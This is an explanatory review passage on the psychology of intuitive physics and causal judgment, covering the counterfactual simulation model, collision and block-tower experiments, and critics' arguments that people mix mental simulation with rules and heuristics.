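Preemption remains a problem for the model. Nearly everyone gave the first ball almost full responsibility and the late ball none, but the model assigns the first ball less because the target would have gone in anyway. One possible fix is to leave spare causes, such as the late ball, out of the simulation. Obstacles would have to stay in, because the next experiment shows that people do take account of an obstacle that made no difference to what happened. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest such a rule but do not regard the problem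 as solved.

### The same collision with a different alternative

The best evidence that people use counterfactuals to judge causes comes from pairs of clips in which the balls move identically. In one pair, ball A hits ball B, and B misses the gate. In the first clip, a brick blocks B's original path, so B would have missed even without A. In the second, the brick is elsewhere, and B would have gone in without A. Another pair differs only in whether a teleport is on. B never enters the teleport in either clip, but without A it would have entered and, if the teleport was on, come out heading for the gate.

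Eighty-two people judged 18 clips of this kind. They said that A had prevented a goal when B would otherwise have scored, but not when the brick or the disabled teleport would have stopped B anyway. Their judgments of whether A had caused B to go in showed the same contrast. How narrowly B scored or missed made little or no difference.

Everyone also judged what would have happened without A. These answers correlated with causal judgments at 0.99 among people who gave them first and 0.92 among people who judged causes first. The lower figure is the fairer test because people saw each clip again with A removed after giving their counterfactual answer, so the first group already knew what would have happened when they judged causes. In an earlier study with 18 simpler clips, separate groups of 41 people answered the two questions, and the average answers correlated at 0.96.

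One reply from defenders of process theories is that the question may have invited people to think about alternatives, since saying that A "prevented" a goal already implies that there would otherwise have been one. On this view, the results don't show that people need a counterfactual to see A push B. The psychologist Phillip Wolff's force dynamics model, the best-developed process account, distinguishes "caused" from "enabled" by whether an object was already heading for the end point before another acted on it. Wolff could perhaps treat a ball with a brick in its way as not heading for the gate. That would fit the data, but working out that the brick lies in the path of a ball that never reached it looks very much like considering a counterfactual.

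The three-ball clips provide a better reply. Gerstenberg's group compared the CSM with a rival model that used ten visible features, such as speed, contact and transfer of force, instead of counterfactuals. The rival's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.77, worse than the full CSM but better than the whether-cause test alone. Its most important feature by far was transfer of force, which matched the how-cause score exactly in these clips. The how-cause test therefore expresses the process theorists' main idea in counterfactual terms, and its success does not show that people imagine nudging a ball rather than simply notice a push. One group of participants relied mostly on how-causation, while a larger group gave more weight to whether-causation and sufficiency.

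People may also form a quick impression of causation and later overrule it. Wolff and Shepard (2013) showed an animation in which a person hits a fire hydrant just as a town's lights go out. Almost everyone reported feeling for a moment that the blow had caused the blackout, but most concluded that it had not. Process theories could be right about the first impression even if the considered judgment depends on counterfactuals.

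### Where people look

If people simulate B's path without A, their eyes might follow that path. In *Eye-tracking causality* (2017), Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues recorded eye movements while people watched 18 collisions, each shown twice. One group judged whether A had caused or prevented a goal, with instructions that avoided counterfactual language. A second judged whether B would have gone in without A. A third judged only the actual outcome, such as whether B went through the middle of the gate. The analysis included ten people in each group, chosen from 40 volunteers for having the least missing eye-tracking data.

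The researchers counted rapid eye movements that ended near the path B would have taken beyond the point of collision. Before the balls met, these made up 23% of eye movements in the causal group, 22% in the counterfactual group and 6% in the outcome group. In a second analysis, which classified looks throughout each clip, people in the causal group looked along this path more often when it was hard to tell whether B would have gone in. The more often someone looked there, the better the CSM predicted their judgments. The correlation was 0.79, but with only ten people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.95.

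The outcome group shows that people don't automatically look along B's original path, so the causal question must have prompted them to do it. But these looks came before the collision, when B's path without A was still a possible future rather than a counterfactual. Gerstenberg and colleagues accept this and argue that people were working out the alternative early so that they could use it later. That is plausible, since viewers knew the question in advance and saw each clip twice. In many clips, however, A's path after the collision overlapped with the path B would have taken, so some of the looks may have been predictions about A. A glance along a straight line also can't show whether someone is simulating the motion step by step or simply extending the line. A harder test would be to show each clip once, ask the causal question only afterwards, and use paths that bend and don't overlap.

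### Bricks that hold up other bricks

People readily say that one brick in a stable tower keeps the others up, even though nothing is moving. *Mental Jenga* (Zhou, Smith and colleagues, 2023) applied the CSM to such towers. In two experiments with 42 towers each, some people judged which or how many red bricks would fall off the table if a black brick weren't there, and others judged how responsible the black brick was for the red ones staying on. In a third experiment, people answered questions about a single white brick. Each group had between 31 and 43 people after exclusions.

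In the first two experiments, the more bricks one group expected to fall, the more responsibility another group assigned to the black brick, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.91. In the third, responsibility judgments correlated at 0.93 with the judged chance that the white brick would fall. Across the three experiments, the model correlated with responsibility judgments at 0.79, 0.90 and 0.79, compared with 0.69, 0.78 and 0.66 for a rival model based on visible features.

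The rival model did better when the researchers fitted it to each experiment separately. In the second experiment, the number of bricks above the black one correlated with responsibility judgments at 0.84 by itself, and all the features together reached 0.89, almost as high as the CSM. But the features that worked best changed from one experiment to the next, while the CSM used the same settings throughout. Battaglia and colleagues claimed the same advantage for simulation in 2013.

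The simulation model also relies on the rule that removing a brick first disturbs only the bricks above it, leaving the others "asleep" until something hits them. In one tower, removing the top brick would make a brick beneath it fall, but only 3 of 43 people expected this. The model made the same mistake because of this rule, not its physics. Zhou and colleagues accept that people probably combine simulation with visual shortcuts. They also estimate that each person's answers were most consistent with running just one simulation.

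Overdetermination is a problem here too. If three bricks hold up a fourth and any two would be enough, the fourth stays up when one is removed, yet each of the three seems partly responsible. And in one tower, people gave the white brick a 53% chance of falling but rated the black brick's responsibility at only 18 out of 100, perhaps because several other bricks stood between them in the chain of events.

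### Choosing what to change

In the experiments, researchers told people which ball or brick to consider. Everyday events have many causes, and people tend to pick out the abnormal one. For example, they blame a forest fire on the match instead of the oxygen, although the fire needed both. The counterfactual simulation model (CSM) does not explain this choice, and the researchers avoided the issue in their experiments by making each ball equally likely to help, hinder or do nothing.

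Even when the candidate cause is a particular brick, people could imagine its absence in different ways. The brick could vanish, or someone could pull it out and jostle its neighbours. Zhou's group added random upward pushes to the model to represent the jostling, and versions without them generally matched people's answers less well. The assumption is reasonable, but the researchers chose it because it fitted those answers, so the fit is weak evidence that people imagine pulling the brick out.

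Researchers have extended the counterfactual simulation model beyond collisions and towers. To judge whether an omission caused an outcome, the model simulates what would have happened if a ball that lay still had hit the target. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) applies the same approach to people who help or hinder one another. If one character moves a box out of another's way, the helper's responsibility depends on how likely the other would have been to fail without help. Such judgments require a model of how people plan and choose as well as one of how objects move.

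## The case against simulation, and the replies

The main critics of the intuitive physics engine are the computer scientist Ernest Davis, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and the psychologists Ethan Ludwin-Peery and Todd Gureckis. They accept that something like simulation plays a part in some physical reasoning. In *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) say that simulation can work when the task is prediction, the starting situation is fully known, and the person has a reasonably good theory of how things will change. They think everyday reasoning often doesn't meet these conditions and relies on rules, memory, analogy and other methods. They also argue that people reach many conclusions that no simulation could give them, and make large errors that a physics engine would not make.

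### The shirt in the lost suitcase

Suppose you lock a shirt in a suitcase and check the suitcase onto a flight to Chicago. The airline loses it, and three days later it turns up in Dallas, battered but still locked. You can be sure the shirt is inside. You could not have simulated the journey, because you don't know what happened to the suitcase or even what range of journeys to sample from. But you can infer the answer immediately from the simple rule that an object in a closed container stays there. You can use the same rule to infer that an eel is still in its covered tank, even if you don't know how eels swim.

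People also reason about objects before they know the details. Before you have chosen a dining table, you know that you couldn't carry it home on a bicycle. Sometimes the best evidence isn't physical. If you simulated a baseball pitch from a rough impression of how the ball left the pitcher's hand, you would give it little chance of arriving near the batter. You would predict better by relying on the fact that professional pitchers are accurate.

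Even when simulation is possible, a person still has to decide what to simulate. A weight on a string might swing, spin, fly off or get tangled, and each case calls for a different simplification of the string. Davis and colleagues argue that choosing the simplification is itself physical reasoning, and that a physics engine does not make this choice.

Defenders of simulation concede part of this. In *Mind Games*, Ullman and colleagues claimed only that many physical inferences depend on a mental physics engine. Some of the best evidence for the rule about containers also comes from Tenenbaum's side. In a 2013 experiment by Kevin Smith, Tenenbaum and others, people watched a ball bounce around a table and kept updating their guess about whether it would reach a red or a green target first. A noisy simulation matched most of their guesses. But when the layout forced the ball to reach one target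 first, people knew the answer much sooner than the simulation predicted, apparently because they had noticed that the ball was shut in.

A defender could still say that you simulate the suitcase's journey roughly, leaving out most of the details. Davis and colleagues reply that the more a model leaves out, the less it differs from reasoning with logical statements, and the theory becomes "nebulous". They are right about the suitcase, where the rule works because it ignores the journey. But we can't learn from such examples how often people use rules when they could have simulated.

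### Balance beams

A balance beam tips toward the side with the greater torque, which is weight multiplied by distance from the pivot. Two blocks placed four notches out (2 × 4 = 8) produce more torque than three blocks placed two notches out (3 × 2 = 6). The psychologist Robert Siegler proposed in 1976 that young children look only at weight. Later they consider distance when the weights are equal. Then they realise that weight and distance can compensate for each other but don't know how to combine them, and many adults never get much further than this.

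People's errors about balance beams are a problem for the 2013 tower model because a balance beam is a kind of tower. The program that stacked blocks at random for those experiments would occasionally build one. Slight misperception of the blocks' positions explained people's errors about towers, but Marcus and Davis found that it could not explain their errors about beams.

In *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics*, Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023) suspected that the usual balance-beam diagrams encourage people to use rules, since they show identical blocks at marked distances. They made realistic pictures of beams without distance markers and varied the blocks' shapes, the materials or the pivot. Even on the plainest beams, Siegler's method could not assign a rule to 41 of the 98 people (42%) in the first three experiments, whereas in earlier studies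 it had typically failed for fewer than 10%.

Neither rules nor simulation alone could explain the answers, so the researchers combined them. In their model, people first check whether the beam looks symmetrical and, if it does, expect it to balance. If it doesn't look symmetrical, some people simulate it, while others first compare the weights and simulate only if neither side is noticeably heavier. Guessing makes up the remaining 8% of the mix.

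The researchers also proposed a reason for choosing one strategy over another:

$$\text{value of a strategy} = E[\text{usefulness of its answer} - \text{cost of using it}]$$

Here *E* means the average over the problems a person expects to meet. A crude rule can be worth using if it is usually right and saves a lot of effort. When the researchers changed which beams people could expect, the mix of strategies changed in line with this formula.

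This is a good reply to the claim that beams rule out simulation, but it is also a large concession. Two of the three people who proposed the intuitive physics engine now say that general physical reasoning needs both simulation and rules.

### The cut pendulum

When a pendulum's string is cut, the ball drops straight down if it was at the end of its swing and falls in a curve if it was at the bottom. Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), in *Different physical intuitions exist between tasks, not domains*, gave the same people three versions of this problem. The participants drew the ball's path on still pictures, placed a bucket to catch the ball from a moving pendulum, and chose when to release the ball so that it would land in a fixed bucket. Their drawings were often badly wrong, and different people made different mistakes. In the two bucket tasks, their answers were consistent with accurate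 physics applied to uncertain perceptions.

Smith and his co-authors conclude that people have more than one system of physical knowledge, and that they use a less accurate one when they draw. If so, errors in drawings, like those about the curved tube, are weak evidence about the system people use to catch things.

Davis and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same results. They argue that if people don't reliably use Newtonian simulation even for cut pendulums, the theory's proponents have to specify which problems people do use it for. Until they do, the theory makes no general, testable predictions.

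The results show that a bad drawing doesn't prove a bad prediction. They are weaker evidence that people simulate when they place a bucket, because someone could learn from experience where falling things land without simulating the fall. People also drew on still pictures but used the buckets with a moving pendulum, so the tasks differed in more than the kind of answer. A fairer comparison would show everyone the same moving pendulum and ask some people to draw the path and others to place the bucket.

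### Lost blocks and events out of order

The critics also ran their own experiments. In *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019) tested three things they think any simulation must do: keep track of every object, advance them all on the same clock, and produce consistent probabilities. A journal version, *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, followed in 2021.

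In the first experiment, 100 people saw an unstable tower of ten blocks and four pictures of collapsed towers, and had to choose the picture that showed how it would end up. The other three pictures were impossible because, for example, they had one to three blocks missing, an extra block, or a block of a different shape or colour. People answered an average of 6.33 out of 14 questions correctly, compared with 3.5 expected from guessing. They noticed missing blocks fairly often, but on the two questions where one block had changed shape, they averaged only 0.38 correct answers, fewer than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

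A simulation could safely ignore colour, but not shape, because a plank and a cube fall differently. Leaving out a block would also change how the others fell. Still, the task may measure effort as much as simulation. The original tower stayed on the screen, so people could have got many answers right by comparing the blocks one by one. Only three people made no mistakes. Half of the group said they had used rules, and only 19 described simulation alone.

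The second experiment used two-second clips of pairs of events, such as a red ball and a blue ball rolling down separate ramps. Sixty people judged which ball would reach the ground first. They averaged 4.77 correct answers out of 12, below the 6 expected from guessing. The researchers had designed the clips to mislead, for instance by making the eventual loser move faster at first.

Because of that design, the score doesn't show how often people get the order wrong in everyday life. The errors still need an explanation, though. The complete scenes lasted about ten seconds, so small errors in a simulation would have had time to build up. But random errors would push the score toward 6, not below it, so people must have had a systematic bias toward the ball that seemed to be ahead.

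### The physical conjunction fallacy

The third experiment is the most direct challenge to the 2013 model. Sixty people watched clips in which a cannonball flew toward a falling pink sphere above grass with a hole in it. Each clip stopped before the two could collide. People rated how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass. At another point, they saw the same clip and rated how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere *and* the sphere would then end up on the grass.

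The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen. But people rated it 7.29 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.92 to 10.67, and 72% of them showed a difference in that direction. Judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

Counting the results of complete simulations cannot produce this pattern. Suppose a person runs *N* simulations. Let $g_i$ be 1 if the sphere lands on the grass in run *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_i$ record in the same way whether the cannonball hits it. Then

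$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i g_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

If the sphere lands on the grass in six out of ten simulations, it can be hit and then land there in at most six. A person who runs a few new simulations for each question might, by chance, judge both events together to be more likely than the landing alone. But over many people and clips, chance would not make the average estimate for both events higher than the average for the landing.

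Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, accepted the finding and dropped the assumption that simulations are complete. They proposed that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant to the question. The question about both events mentions the cannonball, so everyone includes it. The question about the grass does not, so people sometimes leave it out and imagine the sphere falling straight down. In symbols,

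$$P(G) = s\left[P(H)P(G \mid H) + P(\text{no } H)P(G \mid \text{no } H)\right] + (1-s)P(G \mid \text{no } H)$$

*G* means that the sphere lands on the grass, *H* means that the cannonball hits it, and *s* is the probability that a person includes the cannonball.

Suppose the sphere starts above the hole. It has an 80% chance of being hit by the cannonball, a 70% chance of landing on the grass if hit, and a 5% chance if not. The probability that it is hit and lands on the grass is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. A complete simulation gives 57% for landing on the grass alone, because it adds the small chance that the sphere lands there without being hit. If people leave out the cannonball 13% of the time when judging the grass alone, their average estimate falls to about 50%. They then commit the fallacy, because that estimate is lower than the 56% for both events together.

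To test the model, Bass and colleagues asked 60 people about 15 scenes. Participants rated the probabilities on the right-hand side of the equation as well as the two in the original experiment, which left only *s* to estimate. The best value was 0.87, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.95. Across the scenes, the model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the difference between people's two ratings and at 0.94 with their ratings for the grass alone.

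The researchers had also predicted where the fallacy would appear. Overall, the 15 scenes did not produce it, and people rated both events together 5.9 points lower than the grass event alone. But in the four scenes most like the critics' clips, people rated both events together 9 points higher. As predicted, the difference was greater when the cannonball was heading more directly for the sphere, and it rose and then fell as the sphere's starting position moved across the hole.

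The correlation of 0.91 makes the fit look better than it is. A complete simulation would also predict much of the variation between scenes, since a sphere that starts over the grass can easily land there without being hit. The model's typical error for the difference between the two ratings was 13 points, larger than the fallacy itself. People also committed the fallacy in some scenes where the model predicted little or none. The better evidence for partial simulation is that the interval for *s* excludes 1, the value for complete simulation, and that the fallacy appeared and disappeared roughly as the model predicted.

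The model also took its probabilities from people's own ratings instead of a physics engine. It therefore shows that people may forget the cannonball, but not that they simulate the rest of the scene, since someone using rules could forget it too. In the critics' experiment, however, people who said they had simulated the scene made larger errors than the others. That fits incomplete simulation better than the idea that people make the error because they aren't simulating.

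Partial simulation does not yet explain every case of the fallacy. The critics also found it with block towers and in scenes with only one moving object, where there is no second one to leave out.

### One object at a time

Leaving things out would make sense if people can imagine very little movement at once. Balaban and Ullman (2025) tested this in *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, with nine pre-registered experiments and 313 people. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), people watched a ball bounce as if on a racquetball court until it vanished, then had to imagine its motion continuing. Others did the same with two balls that bounced at different rates.

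People's estimates were close to the truth with one ball. With two, a model that moves one ball at a time fitted their answers better than a model that moves both together. The difficulty of making two responses did not explain the result. Strong cues that the balls belonged together eased the limit but did not remove it.

If people simulate the red ball's descent and then the blue ball's, they aren't tracking both over the same period of simulated time. This could explain why they are poor at judging which will land first, but not why they favoured the ball that was ahead early on.

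The same limit is a problem for the tower model. Davis and Marcus had pointed out years earlier that a physics engine must move all the blocks in a falling tower together, because a force at one end can affect the other. They cited Mary Hegarty's finding that people work out pulley systems piece by piece, following the chain of causes. If people can move only one imagined object at a time, they can't be simulating ten falling blocks the way the 2013 model does. They might treat the tower as one or two large objects, or the limit might apply only to deliberate imagination, not to quick judgments of stability. Either explanation could be right, but each needs its own evidence.

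### When people stop simulating

If simulation is this limited, people need another method for harder problems. Sosa, Gershman and Ullman (2022), in *Combining mental simulation and abstract reasoning explains people's reaction time*, proposed that people mix simulation with shortcuts. In the full study, *Blending simulation and abstraction for physical reasoning* (2025), people judged whether a falling ball would touch a target. They took longer when they could not draw a straight line along the ball's path, even when a simulation would have taken the same time. They also made the errors that such lines would produce. These response times and errors support the proposal better than a match to people's answers alone would.

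Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics*, looked for the point at which people switch between simulation and heuristics. They showed 42 students pictures of cups containing marbles, in 54 combinations of cup, marble and filling height, and asked how far each cup would have to tilt before a marble fell out. On average, the students' answers were 7.8 degrees too high when the true angle was below about 65 degrees and 9.9 degrees too low when it was above that.

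The researchers suggest that people simulate small tilts but switch to a rule when the simulation would take too long. Their rule adds up the effects of the cup's shape, the marbles' shape and size, and how full the cup is.

| Model | Correlation with people's answers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 0.77 | 17.5 degrees |
| Rule only | 0.73 | 12.1 degrees |
| Simulation up to 68 degrees, then the rule | 0.83 | 10.0 degrees |

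A simpler explanation is that people who are unsure often give answers too close to the middle of a scale. This alone would make their estimates too high for small angles and too low for large ones, without any change of method. The response slider ran from 0 to 135 degrees, so its midpoint was 67.5 degrees, almost exactly where the model switches. Li and colleagues also fitted the switching point to the same answers they used to judge the model. Repeating the experiment with a slider that ended at 180 degrees would help, because the switching point should stay near 68 degrees if it reflects a real limit on simulation, but move if it reflects a bias toward the middle.

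### Can any error count against the theory?

At the Vision Sciences Society symposium in 2026, Ullman said that even supporters of mental simulation recognise that people can't be running a perfect simulation. He listed several approximations, including rough representations of bodies, partial simulation and a limit on the number of objects. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this work aims to predict both people's successes and their systematic failures.

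A weakness of the simulation theory is that it can now explain almost any result. Its defenders can attribute correct judgments to simulation, and errors to a simulation that left something out, limited capacity or a switch to a rule. Rule-based theories have the same weakness, since their defenders can add a new rule for each new result.

An approximation is testable when it predicts a particular error that other explanations don't. The idea that people simulate objects as rough bodies meets this standard fairly well because, as Gizdov and colleagues note, random noise would not make people expect earlier collisions at hollows than at bulges.

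Researchers could test partial simulation in a similar way. If people commit the conjunction fallacy because they forget the cannonball, a question that mentions it should eliminate the error: "How likely is the sphere to end up on the grass, whether or not the cannonball hits it?" The theory also limits the size of the error. If people leave out the cannonball 13% of the time, the fallacy can't exceed 13 points in any scene. Researchers could keep that figure fixed and test it on new clips. If the fallacy persisted with the new question or regularly exceeded 13 points, this version of partial simulation would be wrong.

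If people can simulate only one object at a time, deciding which of two balls will land first should take them about as long as following each ball separately, added together. To test the idea of mixed strategies, researchers would have to measure the effort and accuracy of each method on one set of problems, then predict which method people will use on another set before collecting any more answers. The balance-beam study came closest to this when it changed the beams that people could expect, but the researchers did not pre-register it. By 2022 the US National Science Foundation was funding Smith for "adversarial collaborative research" on intuitive physics, an arrangement in which opponents could agree on such predictions before seeing the data.
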